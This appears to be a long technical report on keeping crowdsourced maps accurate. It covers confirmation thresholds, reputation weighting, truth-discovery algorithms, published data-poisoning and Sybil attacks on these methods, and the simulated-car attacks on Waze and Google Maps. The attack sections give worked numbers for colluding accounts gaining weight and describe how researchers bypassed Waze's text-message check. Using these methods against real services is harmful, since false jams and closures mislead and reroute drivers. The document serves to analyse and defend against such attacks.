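Busy roads need a different rule. If the operator counts reports and never discards them, false reports on an unchanged road will eventually reach any threshold. With a 5% false-report rate, three false reports build up after 60 cars on average. That takes five days on the quiet road but half an hour on the busy one, so the map would fill with false changes where it had the most contributors.

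Counting the cars that report nothing solves this. On the busy road, the rule could be to accept a change when at least five of ten consecutive cars report it, and ten cars pass in five minutes. If the errors are independent, about one batch of ten in 16,000 would lead to accepting a false change, and a real change would be missed in fewer than 1% of batches. The same rule would take 20 hours on the quiet road.

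The quiet road therefore has to make do with fewer reports, which also makes it easier to attack.

The threshold should also depend on the harm of each kind of mistake. Let F be the cost of showing a false change and M the cost of withholding a real one. Showing the change costs less on average when its probability is greater than

F / (F + M)

If failing to warn of debris on a motorway is ten times as bad as a false warning, the threshold is 1/11, or 9%, and a single report is enough. If a false closure and a missed closure are equally bad, the threshold is 50% and the operator should wait for two reports. A wrong increase in a speed limit might be thirty times as bad as a late one, which puts the threshold at 97%, and three independent reports just reach it. If a shared cause is holding the probability at 34%, no number of reports from the same fleet will raise it to 97%, and somebody has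 to check the road another way.

These costs are hard to estimate, and the formula leaves out the option of waiting for one more car. But it shows why one threshold for a whole map is a poor choice. An operator could warn drivers about possible debris on evidence far too weak to justify changing the permanent map.

In *Incremental Crowd-Source Data Fusion and Map Update Method Based on Driving Data*, presented in April 2025, Hu, Wu and colleagues put a "change layer" of provisional changes between the raw detections and the HD map. New signs go into this layer first, and later drives refine their positions there. They argue that the detections are too uncertain to go straight onto the map.

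### Silence as evidence of removal

The evidence that a sign has been removed comes from cars that pass and report nothing. With the detector from the worked example, a car reports nothing 95% of the time if the sign is gone and 20% of the time if it is still there. Each pass without a report therefore multiplies the odds of removal by 0.95 / 0.20 = 4.75, much less than the 16 for a positive report. If 1% of signs have been removed, the probability of removal is 5% after one such pass, 19% after two, 52% after three and 96% after five.

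The operator can use this evidence only if it knows that a car passed with a working camera and a view of the right spot. If an app sends only reports, the operator can't tell an empty road from one full of drivers who noticed nothing. Recording every pass solves this problem, but it requires collecting location data from drivers who have nothing to report.

Errors are especially likely to be correlated when cars fail to report a sign, because many things can hide it from all of them. If branches, snow or parked lorries hide 1% of existing signs from every passing car, five passes without a report give a 43% probability that the sign has been removed, instead of 96%. Comparing passes on different days helps with a parked lorry but not with a branch that hides the sign all summer.

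Some newer systems look for missing objects directly. *RTMap* (Du, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a neural network that compares a car's camera images with the stored map and sorts map elements into those it finds again, those that seem outdated and those that are new. On recorded drives with changes such as added or deleted pedestrian crossings, it classified 48.9% of changed scenes and 66.0% of unchanged scenes correctly, compared with 40.0% and 68.2% for an older method.

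The paper calls this performance robust, but it is not much better than guessing. The network flags 48.9% of changed scenes and 34.0% of unchanged ones, so one flag has a likelihood ratio of about 1.4 and would raise a 1% prior to 1.4%. An operator would need about 180 passes on average to gain as much evidence as three reports provide in the worked example, even if errors were independent from pass to pass. They probably wouldn't be, since the same network would be processing the same scene. The detector in the worked example would need four or five passes.

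Du and colleagues also leave temporary obstructions mostly to future work. Their current system relies on later drives to outvote temporary results, and they suggest adding a component to distinguish a lasting change from something that briefly blocks the view.

### What tests with fleets have found

The worked example treats each place separately, while studies of fleets usually measure the quality of a whole stretch of map. Badibanga Kalenda and colleagues simulated 1.2 km of city road with 33 traffic signs, running each fleet size ten times. The F1 score rose from about 0.75 with five cars to about 0.95 with more than 25, then levelled off, though the signs' positions kept getting more accurate. They conclude that about 30 journeys are enough for this stretch. At one contributing car every two hours, collecting them would take two and a half days.

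One report can confirm another only if the software correctly recognises that both describe the same object. With 50 cars, the best clustering method had a precision of 93.5% and a recall of 87.9%, which corresponds to finding 29 of the 33 signs and reporting two that did not exist. That method sorted the detections by type of sign before grouping them by position. Without the sorting, F1 fell from 90.6% to 71.2%, because the software merged different signs that stood close together, often on the same pole.

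The proposed system keeps asking cars for data until the map is good enough, which is a sensible alternative to requiring a fixed number of reports. In the simulation, the researchers could measure quality against a perfect reference map. An operator has no such map of a road that has just changed, and would have to judge quality partly by how well the reports agree. Cars that share a fault agree closely, so the operator might stop collecting data too early.

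Real drives show shared errors. Hu and colleagues recorded 15 drives in Shanghai, about 80 km in total, using two devices, and compared the results with an HD map containing 91 signs. Signs from a single drive were 7.50 m out of place on average, and combining drives reduced this to 5.66 m. The researchers had noticed that signs detected in the same run of images were usually displaced by the same amount in the same direction. They therefore used signs already on the map to measure this displacement and subtracted it from the positions of the new signs, which cut the mean error to 3.69 m.

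So correcting the shared error helped slightly more than averaging did. The correction works only where the map already has reliable signs nearby. If an earlier false contribution had moved those signs, the correction would shift the new ones too.

In a separate test, Hu and colleagues deleted signs from the map and checked whether data from the drives would restore them. Recall was 58.24% and precision 88.33%, equivalent to restoring 53 of the 91 deleted signs and adding seven false ones. They say an update method must also handle signs removed from the road, but they tested only additions.

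Du and colleagues used 15 overlapping clips to examine what second and third drives add to a map. They scored the maps by mean average precision, which is higher when software draws lane lines, road edges and crossings close to their true positions and lower when it invents them. On straight roads, the best single-drive method scored 39.9%, while RTMap scored 45.6% on the second drive and 57.6% on the third. On turns, the single-drive score was 28.0%, and RTMap scored 45.5% on the second drive and 55.4% on the third.

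The gains were uneven. By the third drive on straight roads, lane dividers scored 84.3% and pedestrian crossings 40.9%. On the second drive, RTMap was worse at crossings than the best single-drive method. Du and colleagues also added positioning errors to the data, which lowered the single-drive methods' scores, so part of RTMap's advantage comes from correcting those errors.

More drives can also make a map worse. Shaw, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *CleanMAP*, used a language model that accepts images to score how clearly each picture showed the lane markings. They averaged the scores for each drive's local map and ranked the local maps in six road areas. The mean error in the position of lane lines depended on which maps they combined:

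| Local maps combined | Mean error |
|---|---|
| Best one | 0.30 m |
| Best three | 0.28 m |
| Best five | 0.34 m |
| All, without filtering | 0.37 m |

The best three beat the best one in all six areas, though only by one or two centimetres. The best five did worse than the best one in every area because blurred and glare-filled images added more error than averaging removed. Shaw and colleagues picked three as the best number using these same six areas, so it may not be the best elsewhere.

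The evidence that the language model judges images as people do is weaker than it looks. The model's reported accuracy relative to human raters, 84.88% on 18,937 images from a Xiaopeng G3 car in Beijing, is its average score (7.3) divided by the human average (8.6). The model and the human raters could have those averages and still disagree about which images were good.

None of these four studies included an attacker, and some of the methods might fail badly against deliberately false data. CleanMAP's score, for instance, measures whether lane markings are easy to see, so a sharp picture of false markings could get a high score.

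A demonstration by Toyota and Intel came slightly closer to addressing distrust. *Enabling Trusted HD Mapping Data Updates in a Multi-organizational Distributed Edge*, by the connected-car industry group AECC, reports that two vehicles uploaded data showing a traffic accident and a third uploaded data showing congestion. Servers belonging to different parts of the network cross-checked the data using a blockchain, a record that several organisations maintain together, and a fourth vehicle then downloaded the updated map.

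The team tested whether the system would handle invalid vehicle credentials, but not whether it would reject a false accident report from a vehicle with valid ones. AECC gives no error rates. It notes that honest sources can disagree because one camera may record the moment before a crash and another the crash itself. A rule that all observers must agree would reject such a crash.

### The number of mappers and the accuracy of OpenStreetMap

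The idea that more observers make a map more accurate is older than these fleets. Programmers have a similar saying, Linus' law, that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." In 2010, Muki Haklay, a geographer at University College London, and his colleagues tested whether it applied to OpenStreetMap. According to OpenStreetMap's blog, positional accuracy improved with the number of contributors per square kilometre. Most of the gain came from the first contributors, and they found little improvement in the position of English roads beyond about 15.

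If an area has fifteen contributors, most of them may never have worked on a particular street, so the total doesn't show how many people confirmed each road. The link between the number of contributors and accuracy could also have other causes. A city centre may have both more mappers and better aerial photographs than a village, in which case its roads would be more accurate even if the extra mappers checked nothing.

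A plausible explanation for the levelling-off is that volunteers mostly choose to fix large errors. Somebody will fix a road that runs through a lake, but few people notice one that is four metres out of place. Simulated mappers who prefer large errors and leave small ones alone produce a similar curve. In those simulations, the mappers' skill matters as well as their number, so a few good mappers can do better than many poor ones.

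Positional accuracy is also a poor guide to most of the vandalism in OpenStreetMap and Google Maps. The school in Kirkuk was in the right place on the map when its label read "Iranian Consulate". Names and categories can't be averaged like coordinates, so an operator has to decide which contributor to believe. Foody, See and colleagues (2015) studied this kind of data in *Accurate attribute mapping from volunteered geographic information*, considering both the number of volunteers and their quality. They estimated each volunteer's quality using only the data the volunteers had contributed.

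## Does weighting contributors by their record help, and can it be exploited?

Reputation weighting gives each contributor influence according to how accurate their past contributions appear to have been. If two contributors give different names for the same school, for example, the operator can favour the one who is usually right. The operator can measure accuracy by checking contributions against a better source, such as a survey car, but these checks are expensive. Many methods avoid this expense by estimating accuracy from agreement between contributors, which attackers can exploit by agreeing with one another.

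### Scores from checked contributions

A common score comes from the beta distribution, which describes uncertainty about a probability. If checks confirm a of someone's contributions and refute b of them, then

score = (a + 1) / (a + b + 2)

A contributor's score is the expected chance that their next contribution is right, assuming every value of that chance was equally likely before the first check. A newcomer scores 1/2. With no refuted contributions, someone with one confirmed contribution scores 2/3, and someone with 98 scores 0.99. The standard deviation of that chance measures how uncertain the score is. Nine right out of ten gives a score of 0.83 with a standard deviation of 0.10, while 90 right out of 100 gives 0.89 with a standard deviation of 0.03.

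The update rule turns the score into a weight. Suppose a contributor answers a yes-or-no question correctly with probability p, whichever answer is true. The likelihood ratio of their report is then p / (1 − p), and on the log scale, where evidence adds up, the weight is

w = ln( p / (1 − p) )

A score of 0.9 gives a weight of 2.2 and a score of 0.99 gives 4.6, so one contributor at 0.99 slightly outweighs two at 0.9. A newcomer at 0.5 has a weight of 0. An operator that knows most newcomers are honest would give them a higher starting score, for example by crediting everyone with a few imaginary confirmed contributions.

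A good score falls slowly, so an attacker could spend a month correcting street names and then use that record to falsely mark a road as closed. One false contribution lowers the score of the contributor with 98 confirmed ones from 0.99 to 0.98, and ten lower it to 0.90. It would take 99 to bring it below a newcomer's score.

The usual remedy is to give older contributions less weight. If the operator multiplies both counts by 0.9 before adding each new check, a record never counts for more than ten contributions. The highest possible score is then 0.92, and seven false contributions in a row bring it below 0.5. But this limit also applies to honest experts, and a poisoner's bad record fades as fast as a good one. Fading also doesn't stop the first false closure, which is still weighted by the contributor's full score. To prevent that, the operator has to limit what any contributor can change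 alone, whatever their record, or keep separate scores for street names and closures.

A long record works better on people who want lasting influence. Hao and Duan model users who are biased rather than malicious. Such a user may report truthfully, even against their own preference, because the platform would otherwise ignore their reports. For a platform with a single biased user, Hao and Duan design a rule that commits the platform in advance to how it will respond over many periods. The rule keeps the user truthful throughout and works better the more periods there are. It would do little to stop an attacker who wants one false closure and will then abandon the account.

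Hao and Duan also point out that Waze drivers can hide their identities when they post. Reputation weighting requires at least the operator to link each account's reports over time, and that history shows where a person drives. *RDPP-TD* (2025), which proposes a reputation scheme for data collected with phones, lists reputation, names and locations among the sensitive attributes that such a system has to protect.

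Checks also have to be hard to recognise. Many crowdsourcing platforms use golden tasks, which are questions the operator already knows the answers to. Contributors who can tell which questions are tests can answer those honestly and cheat on the rest, so the thesis *Quality control and cost management in crowdsourcing* proposes camouflaging golden tasks among ordinary ones. This is difficult on a public map because anyone can look up the signs already on it. A sign can serve as a hidden test only if the operator has surveyed it recently and not yet published the result.

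### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Truth discovery algorithms jointly estimate the facts and each contributor's reliability from the contributions alone. The classic method for labels such as "open" and "closed" for a street is the Dawid–Skene model, which Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979. *Crowdsourcing Under Data Poisoning Attacks* (Tahmasebian, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) explains that the model describes each contributor by a confusion matrix, a table of how often they give each answer for each true state. With two possible answers, the table reduces to two numbers, how often the contributor is right about closed streets and how often they are right about open ones.

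Applied to road closures, the method runs as follows:

1. Take the majority answer for each street as a first estimate.
2. Compare every contributor's answers with these estimates to get their error rates, and calculate the overall share of closed streets.
3. Use the error rates to recalculate the probability that each street is closed, by multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio of each report.
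4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results stop changing.

Suppose the method estimates that driver A reports a closure on 90% of closed streets and 5% of open ones, while driver B reports "open" on 99% of open streets and 60% of closed ones. If A reports a street as closed and B reports it as open, a majority vote is tied. But A's report has a likelihood ratio of 0.90 / 0.05 = 18 in favor of a closure, and B's has a ratio of 0.60 / 0.99 = 0.61, because B often misses closures. Together they multiply the odds of a closure by 10.9. If 10% of such streets are closed, the two reports raise the probability of a closure from 10% to 55%.

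A simpler version gives each contributor one accuracy figure for all answers, so it could not have shown that B's "open" is such weak evidence. With the full table, a resident who always reports the street as closed also has no effect on the estimate, because those reports get a likelihood ratio of 1.

Chen, Yang and colleagues show in *Black-Box Data Poisoning Attacks on Crowdsourcing* that these methods are all weighted votes. In the Dawid–Skene model, the weights are the logarithms of the entries in each contributor's confusion matrix. Majority voting is the special case where all weights are equal. *If in a Crowdsourced Data Annotation Pipeline, a GPT-4* (2024) cites a survey of 17 such algorithms that found Dawid–Skene generally reliable. However, Tahmasebian and colleagues note that the usual comparisons involve contributors who vary in skill, not those who plan their answers to mislead.

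For numbers, such as the position of a sign, one widely used method is CRH (Conflict Resolution on Heterogeneous Data). Fang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems*, describe it as two alternating steps. Starting from equal weights, the operator calculates a weighted average for each item:

estimate = Σ (weight × report) / Σ weight

It then adds up each contributor's squared distances from the estimates, over all the items they reported, and sets

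weight = −ln( contributor's squared error / everyone's squared error )

Take a sign that five cars place at 10.0, 10.1, 9.9, 10.0 and 14.0 metres along a road. The plain average is 10.8.

| Report | Squared error from 10.8 | Share of total | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.0 m | 0.64 | 5.0% | 3.00 |
| 10.1 m | 0.49 | 3.8% | 3.26 |
| 9.9 m | 0.81 | 6.3% | 2.76 |
| 10.0 m | 0.64 | 5.0% | 3.00 |
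| 14.0 m | 10.24 | 79.9% | 0.22 |

With these weights the estimate moves to 10.08 m, and a second round brings it to 10.01 m. The method has removed nearly all of the outlier's influence without anyone checking the sign.

If an attacker sends the 14.0 m report from five accounts, against the same four honest reports, the average is 12.22 m, which is closer to the attacker's value than to any honest one. The attacker's accounts therefore each receive a weight of 2.42, while the honest contributors receive 1.89 to 2.07. The weighted estimate moves to 12.42 m, and settles at about 13.04 m if the operator keeps repeating the steps, so reputation weighting makes the map less accurate than a plain average would.

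The arithmetic is the same if the five accounts are honest but make correlated errors, so they also earn a good reputation when agreement is the only test.

### Attackers who earn their weight

Colluders can move a sign even without a majority there, if they report other signs accurately. Suppose six contributors have each reported 100 other signs. Four are honest, and their reports have an average squared distance of 1 m² from the combined positions. The other two are colluders, whose average is only 0.04 m². At one further sign, the honest four report 10.0 m and the colluders report 14.0 m. A plain average would put the sign at 11.3 m, but CRH puts it at 12.4 m because it gives each colluder about three times the weight of an honest contributor.

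Miao, Li and colleagues turned this idea into an attack in 2018. Their false contributors do as much damage as they can while looking normal enough to escape detection. According to Tahmasebian and colleagues, the version for the Dawid–Skene model maximises the number of answers that change plus the accuracy that the algorithm assigns to the false accounts. An adjustable constant sets how much weight the attacker gives the second term relative to the first.

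Fang and colleagues extended the approach to numerical data by treating the attack as an optimisation problem with two levels. At the upper level, the attacker chooses the false values that will shift the estimates for certain items as far as possible. At the lower level, the operator's truth discovery computes estimates and weights from the honest and false values together. The levels interact because each false value also changes the weight of the account that sent it. Finding the exact optimum is impractical, so the researchers alternate between running truth discovery and adjusting the false values to increase the shift. They keep every false value within the range of the honest ones so that a simple outlier filter would not catch them.

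In the resulting attack, the false accounts agree with the majority on targets where they have little chance of changing the result, which raises their weight on the remaining targets. When false accounts made up a fifth of the contributors, they ended up with higher weights than the honest ones.

The tests used three datasets:

| Dataset | Contributors | Items | Values | Items attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
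| Synthetic numbers | 500 | 4,000 | 50,000 | 400 |
| Emotion ratings of short texts | 38 | 700 | 7,000 | 60 |
| Temperature forecasts for US cities | 152 | 7,568 | 936,989 | 100 |

On the emotion ratings, which run from −100 to 100, an attack by 10% of contributors produced an average squared error of 93.69, or a typical shift of 9.7 points. Fang and colleagues measure this error against the estimates before the attack, so it doesn't show how far the final ratings were from the truth.

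Very few false contributions achieved this. In this setup, 10% means adding four false accounts to the 38 honest ones, and one false rating to the ten honest ratings of each targeted text. If all eleven ratings had equal weight, the false one would have to be about 106 points from the average of the honest ratings to move the result by 9.7. This suggests that much of the damage came from the weights.

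The attacker behind the 9.7-point shift could also see every honest rating. An attack based on only some of them was weaker, but in most cases still beat sending random values or always sending the highest plausible one. Full knowledge is realistic for OpenStreetMap, which publishes every edit and the name of the account that made it.

Attackers don't need to know the operator's formula either. In SubPac, an attack by Chen and colleagues, they plan false labels against a substitute algorithm and then use them on the real one. Attacks planned against one substitute, Dawid–Skene, carried over well to other methods. Attackers using SubPac also choose which items to label, as contributors to an open map can. They can concentrate on items where honest contributors already disagree, since a few extra votes overturn the result there and dissent doesn't look suspicious. In tests on four real datasets,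 choosing the items and using a substitute both raised the success rate.

Other attackers learn by trial and error. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a survey, describes an attack called DeepPois in which the false contributors see only their own sensor readings and the results that the system announces. Over repeated attempts, the attack improved and scored higher than two simpler ones, but the score was the attack's own reward, which doesn't show how large the errors would be on a map. Each published update gives such an attacker feedback. An operator could slow this learning by publishing less often, but this would also delay true changes.

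### Defences against earned weight

Fang and colleagues tested two defences. The first is a median of weighted averages. It sorts the reports for an item by value, divides them into groups, averages each group using the contributors' weights, and takes the median of those averages. With equal weights and three groups, the five reports of 9.9, 10.0, 10.0, 10.1 and 14.0 m give group averages of 9.95, 10.05 and 14.0 m, so the result is 10.05 m. A lone false value stays in the top group, so it can't affect the median much.

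The defence still fails when five colluders face four honest contributors. The middle group then contains 10.1, 14.0 and 14.0, and the result is 12.7 m. In the experiments, the defence also weakened as the number of attackers grew. When 30% of contributors to the temperature data were malicious, the average squared error was still 14.57 with the defence in place, a typical shift of 3.8 degrees.

In the second defence, the operator calculates how far the estimates would change without each contributor, excludes those who make the largest difference, and runs CRH on the rest. In the experiments this reduced errors more than the median did. But the comparison isn't fair, because the removal method assumes the operator knows that an attack is under way and how many contributors are malicious, and a real operator would know neither.

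Removing contributors for having too much influence could also harm a shared map, because honest contributors have a lot of influence in places where few others go. If only two people map a valley, removing either one will change the estimates there a great deal. The first driver to report a new junction is similarly influential. Fang and colleagues attacked only items with at least ten honest values each, so their results provide little evidence about such places.

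Golden tasks can help because they supply evidence that doesn't come from the crowd. *Towards AI-Empowered Crowdsourcing* (2022) describes a method that groups accounts with similar answers, then uses golden tasks to identify which groups are Sybil identities. This takes fewer golden tasks than testing every account. A strategic attacker will try to avoid detection by making the accounts differ, or by answering honestly whenever a question looks like a test. The survey reports that a later framework, designed for when golden tasks are scarce, remained highly accurate even against strategic Sybil accounts. On a map, similarity alone is weak evidence of a Sybil attack, since honest drivers on one street should all report the same closure.

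### Newcomers and unfamiliar places

Some formulas give newcomers too much weight. CRH, in the form Fang and colleagues use, sums each contributor's squared errors without dividing by the number of contributions. Suppose the squared errors of all contributors add up to 1,000 m². A veteran who has reported 100 signs with an average squared error of 1 m² gets a weight of ln(1,000 / 100) = 2.3. An equally accurate newcomer who has reported one sign gets a weight of ln(1,000 / 1) = 6.9. An attacker would get three times as much influence from a new account as from an established one.

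Dividing by the number of contributions makes the two equal, but it would give unlimited weight to a newcomer whose first report happens to match the estimate exactly. The Gaussian truth model, the other algorithm that Fang and colleagues attacked, avoids this by adding constants to the error and the number of reports. A contributor with little history therefore starts near a default reliability and moves away from it as evidence arrives, just as the added 1 and 2 make the beta score start at one half. The default still has to be low, because an attacker can open many accounts and get the default reliability for each one.

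A single score also ignores differences in what a contributor knows. Someone who has mapped a city centre for ten years may not know which tracks in a distant forest are open to the public. The operator could keep a separate score for each district, but each score would then rest on fewer contributions. A contributor with 100 confirmed contributions and no errors scores 0.99 overall. If those contributions were spread evenly over 20 districts, the contributor would have five in each and score only 0.86 there. As a compromise, the operator could use the overall score as the starting point in a new district and let local checks gradually replace it.

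Detailed records also become unmanageable when there are many possible answers. For its data from south-western Europe alone, the plant-identification app Pl@ntNet would need a confusion matrix of 11,425 by 11,425 species for each of 823,251 users, or about 10¹⁴ numbers in total. Nearly all of them would describe mistakes that the user never had a chance to make.

### Evidence from working projects

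Pl@ntNet is a useful case because it trains its identification model on contributions from the public and has published how it weights them. Users photograph a plant, receive suggestions from the model, and either accept one or name another species. Other users can then vote on the name. Lefort, Affouard and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperative learning of Pl@ntNet's Artificial Intelligence algorithm*, give the weight of a user who has correctly identified n species as

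w = n^0.5 − n^0.2 + 0.74

Species in a user's own observations count in full toward the user's weight, and species in their votes on other people's observations count for a tenth, since someone standing next to the plant can see more than someone looking at a photo. The system works out the correct names from the weighted votes themselves, updates the weights based on those names, and repeats, as other truth discovery methods do. An observation is valid for training when the votes for its leading name weigh at least 2 in total and make up at least 70% of the weight cast.

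A newcomer starts with a weight of 0.74, so it takes three newcomers who agree to validate an observation. A user with eight species has a weight of just over 2 and can validate observations alone. Users with more weight can still overturn the result later.

Reputation weighting lets a project use a lone contribution from someone with a good record, which matters because second opinions are scarce. The south-western European data has 9.0 million votes on 6.7 million observations, and 310,564 of the users voted only once. Lefort and colleagues compared Pl@ntNet's method with a rule from iNaturalist, another nature-recording project. The iNaturalist rule requires at least two votes and two-thirds agreement, and it kept only 23% of the observations for training. Reputation weighting would also help on quiet roads, where few people contribute.

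To measure accuracy, the researchers identified 98 botanical experts among the users and treated their answers as correct for 26,811 observations. Majority vote matched the experts on 97% of these, and Pl@ntNet's method matched them on 99%. Weighting users by how often they agreed with the majority gave 98%. The differences were larger among the 1,263 observations where users disagreed. There, Pl@ntNet's method recovered almost 90% of the species the experts had identified, compared with 71% for majority vote.

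Two features of the test probably make the method look better than it is. Many of the observations had no dissenting vote, so any method that accepted the leading name would have been right. Each method also seems to have combined the experts' votes with the others, and a rule that gives a large weight to people who know many species will tend to agree with experts. The figures describe the accuracy of the labels, and Lefort and colleagues don't report how much the labels improve a model trained on them.

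They didn't test the method against attackers either, and it has some obvious weaknesses. The weight counts the species a user got right and subtracts nothing for wrong ones, so an established user can submit false names without losing weight. Three new accounts that support one another can make an observation valid, and validated observations then add to their weights. The method also ignores location when weighting users, so somebody who learned their species in the Pyrenees has the same weight in Sardinia.

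The identification model can also be trusted too much. When Lefort and colleagues let it vote as an ordinary user, its weight grew until its votes outweighed people's, presumably because it recognises so many species. The next model would then have been trained mainly on the previous one's predictions. The version that worked best gave the model a fixed weight of 1.7, too little to validate anything alone, and counted its vote only when its confidence was at least 0.7. A map operator that scores automatic detectors as well as people would need a similar cap.

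The OpenStreetMap database doesn't weight edits by contributors' experience, and the case for doing so is less certain there. There is no figure for experienced mappers to compare with Mapbox's error rate for new contributors, so that rate doesn't show how much accuracy improves with practice. Experienced mappers may also take on harder edits. People who make many mistakes may leave, which would make the remaining mappers look better even if nobody had learned anything. Reviewers such as Neis also concentrate on newcomers, so they will find a larger share of newcomers' errors.

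Waze uses experience to decide which roads volunteers may edit, rather than to weight their edits. Its map editors have ranks from 1 to 6 and can lock a road so that only editors at or above a given rank can change it. Ordinary editors can also work only near places they have recently driven or in areas assigned to them, which partly addresses the problem of unfamiliar places. Locks protect major roads from beginners and from an attacker's new accounts, but not from an editor who rises through the ranks and then turns dishonest. Waze does not appear to have published error rates by rank. Comparing them would mislead anyway, because senior editors handle the locked motorways while beginners handle side streets. A fair test would compare similar roads with and without locks, and would also count correct changes that were delayed because no editor of high enough rank was available.

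## What stops one attacker from posing as many observers?

Confirmation thresholds, majority votes and reputation scores all count accounts, so they protect a map only if different accounts belong to different people. In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), John Douceur examined whether a computer system can ever verify this when the members of a network know one another only through messages. Each member sees identities, which are names or keys that stay the same across messages, and has to judge how many separate people or machines control them.

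Without a trusted authority to certify identities, an operator can only test newcomers itself or let accepted members vouch for them. Douceur proved that both methods fail except under conditions no large system could meet.

A test must require something that one machine would have difficulty supplying twice. One of Douceur's examples is a computing puzzle. The operator sends a random number y, and the newcomer must find x and z such that hashing x, y and z together gives a number ending in n zero bits. A hash function scrambles its input unpredictably, so the newcomer can only keep trying values, and each extra zero bit doubles the expected work. The operator can check the answer with a single calculation.

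The puzzle has to be easy enough for the weakest honest phone to solve in time. An attacker with ρ times that phone's computing power can then pass as ρ phones, so a server as powerful as 500 such phones gets 500 identities. The operator also has to test all accounts at the same time. If it tests them as they join, one machine can pass the test for any number of accounts, one after another.

Letting members vouch for newcomers makes the problem worse. If the operator accepts any newcomer that q members vouch for, an attacker who gets q identities accepted can use them to vouch for any number of others. Even an attacker with a single cheap phone can get many identities accepted if honest members test newcomers at different times, because the phone can show a different identity to each group of q members. With 1,000 honest members and q = 10, that makes 100 identities.

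An attacker with many accounts can defeat a fixed confirmation threshold by supplying the required number of reports. On the quiet road in the earlier example, raising the threshold from three reports to four lengthens the average wait to confirm a real change from 7.5 hours to 10, while the attacker needs only one more account. A majority vote forces the attacker to outnumber the honest contributors, but if each attacker can present 100 identities, attackers win the vote once they make up about 1% of the people taking part. The colluders who earned high weights in truth discovery could also all be one person.

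Douceur concluded that a large system needs an authority to vouch that each identity belongs to someone different. Some systems rely on one implicitly, for instance when they identify machines by IP addresses, which a central body allocates. According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, Douceur gave no method for ensuring that each person gets only one identity, and in practice this takes a manual or in-person check. A map operator may not need such certainty, since a map can survive a few false accounts as long as each additional one is difficult or expensive to create.

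### Simulated cars on Waze

Fake accounts on Waze took almost no effort to create in the mid-2010s. *Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2015; extended in 2018 as *Ghost Riders*) tested the app with simulated cars. One script registered 1,000 accounts in a day.

The researchers worked on empty roads in the early hours to avoid misleading real drivers, with approval from a university ethics board. They scanned the area continuously for other Waze users and stopped if any came near, which happened in two of the congestion tests. Because of these precautions, any "honest" traffic in the experiments was also simulated, so the tests don't show how Waze would have treated a false jam on a busy street.

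A single simulated phone could place a false accident, police alert, hazard or closure at any of more than 50 locations. Each false report stayed on the map for about 30 minutes. Drivers could remove one with two "not there" responses in a row, but a "thanks" from another account in between reset the count, so an attacker with spare accounts could keep a report on the map while drivers denied it. Google Maps displayed the false accidents, roadworks and objects on the road about two minutes later, without checking them.

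One slow simulated car was also enough to make Waze show a traffic jam on an empty road. Wang and colleagues found this on three roads in Texas and then on 18 more in five other US states and British Columbia. Waze showed congestion when speeds fell below 40 mph on highways, 20 mph on local roads and 15 mph on residential streets. The jam stayed on the map for 25 to 30 minutes if nobody else drove past.

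To see how Waze handled disagreement, the researchers sent slow and fast simulated cars past the same point together. The displayed speed closely fitted this formula:

displayed speed = (majority's speed × number in majority + average speed × number in minority) / total number of cars

Suppose three false cars travel along a highway at 10 mph while four honest ones drive at 65 mph. The average is 41 mph, but the formula gives 55 mph, so it protects the map from a minority of false cars. With four false cars and three honest ones, the average is 34 mph and the formula gives 20 mph. Replacing one honest car with a false one therefore lowers the displayed speed by 35 mph, compared with 8 mph for a plain average.

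An attacker can also keep a jam going. In a 50-minute test, three slow cars and two fast cars representing honest drivers returned every ten minutes, and the congestion never cleared. Waze rerouted a user whenever it estimated that the detour would be faster than the jammed road.

The largest test put 1,000 simulated cars, far more than an empty road required, on a secluded Texas highway at 15 mph. Waze showed a jam after five minutes and kept showing it for the full hour. It did not stop the cars, although all 1,000 ran on one modest server and shared one IP address. An ordinary laptop could run only ten complete simulated phones, but scripts that imitated the app's messages to Waze needed far less computing power.

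Waze made several changes after the researchers contacted it, mostly to protect users' privacy. By October 2015, the app was sending locations only while a user was driving, which reduced the data available to attackers nearly tenfold. After press coverage in April 2016, Waze disabled social features in old versions and encoded the app's messages, but Wang and colleagues decoded them within a day. Waze then required a code sent by text message before it showed identifiable information about nearby users. The researchers bypassed this check with a temporary phone-number service.

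### Google Maps and the drivers who detour

The false jams on Waze did not carry over to Google Maps, but researchers later attacked Google's own traffic estimate (Eryonucu and Papadimitratos, *Sybil-Based Attacks on Google Maps*, 2022). *On the Impact of Sybil-based Attacks on Mobile Crowdsensing for Transportation* (Söderhäll, Alimadadi and Papadimitratos, 2025) describes this attack and the earlier ones on Waze as successes against the real services. The attackers used simulated phones or scripts and had no devices in the places they affected. Another Waze study, *Exploiting Social Navigation* (2014), had already concluded that such an attack took few resources and that many people could carry one out.

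Söderhäll and colleagues built a simple navigation service inside a traffic simulator because measuring the harm to drivers on a live service would be unethical. The simulation covered 24 hours of traffic in Ingolstadt, Germany, with 187,500 vehicles, half of which contributed to the service. The server averaged speeds over the last five minutes and sent each user along the fastest route.

On three empty roads, a single Sybil identity could divert a chosen driver if it moved slowly enough. Where honest users were driving, the attack took 4, 6 or 12 Sybil identities, depending on the roads attacked. The attacker had to make the whole usual route look slower than the second-best one, so the speed of the alternatives mattered as much as the traffic.

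The researchers then ran 54 attacks, covering six sets of roads, three times of day and three durations. They chose the roads by betweenness centrality, a measure of how many shortest routes pass through a point. Sybil identities made up only 3% of all users during the attacks but 76% of those on the targeted roads. Drivers who avoided those roads took 20% longer on average. That figure covers only the part of the journey where their route changed, so it doesn't measure the slowdown in traffic across the city. It also excludes drivers who stayed on the targeted roads, for whom the researchers saw no clear trend.

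The simulation also included no defences, and the attacks did less damage in the morning rush hour. Still, the results suggest that a false jam, like the false closure described earlier, becomes easier to maintain as it diverts the honest drivers who would contradict it.

### Phones that have met

Wang and colleagues proposed a defence based on a physical limit. A simulated car cannot pass a real one, so it cannot pick up a short-range radio signal from it. Their system would work as follows:

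1. The Waze server chooses two phones that appear to be close together, for example within 80 metres.
2. It tells one phone to broadcast a random string as the name of a WiFi network, and the other phone reports the string it receives.
3. If the string is correct, the server records a link between the two accounts. Repeated meetings make the link stronger.
4. A few trusted points, such as hotels and public WiFi networks at known locations, also link to phones that connect there.
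5. An algorithm called SybilRank ranks all accounts by how well their links connect them to the trusted points.

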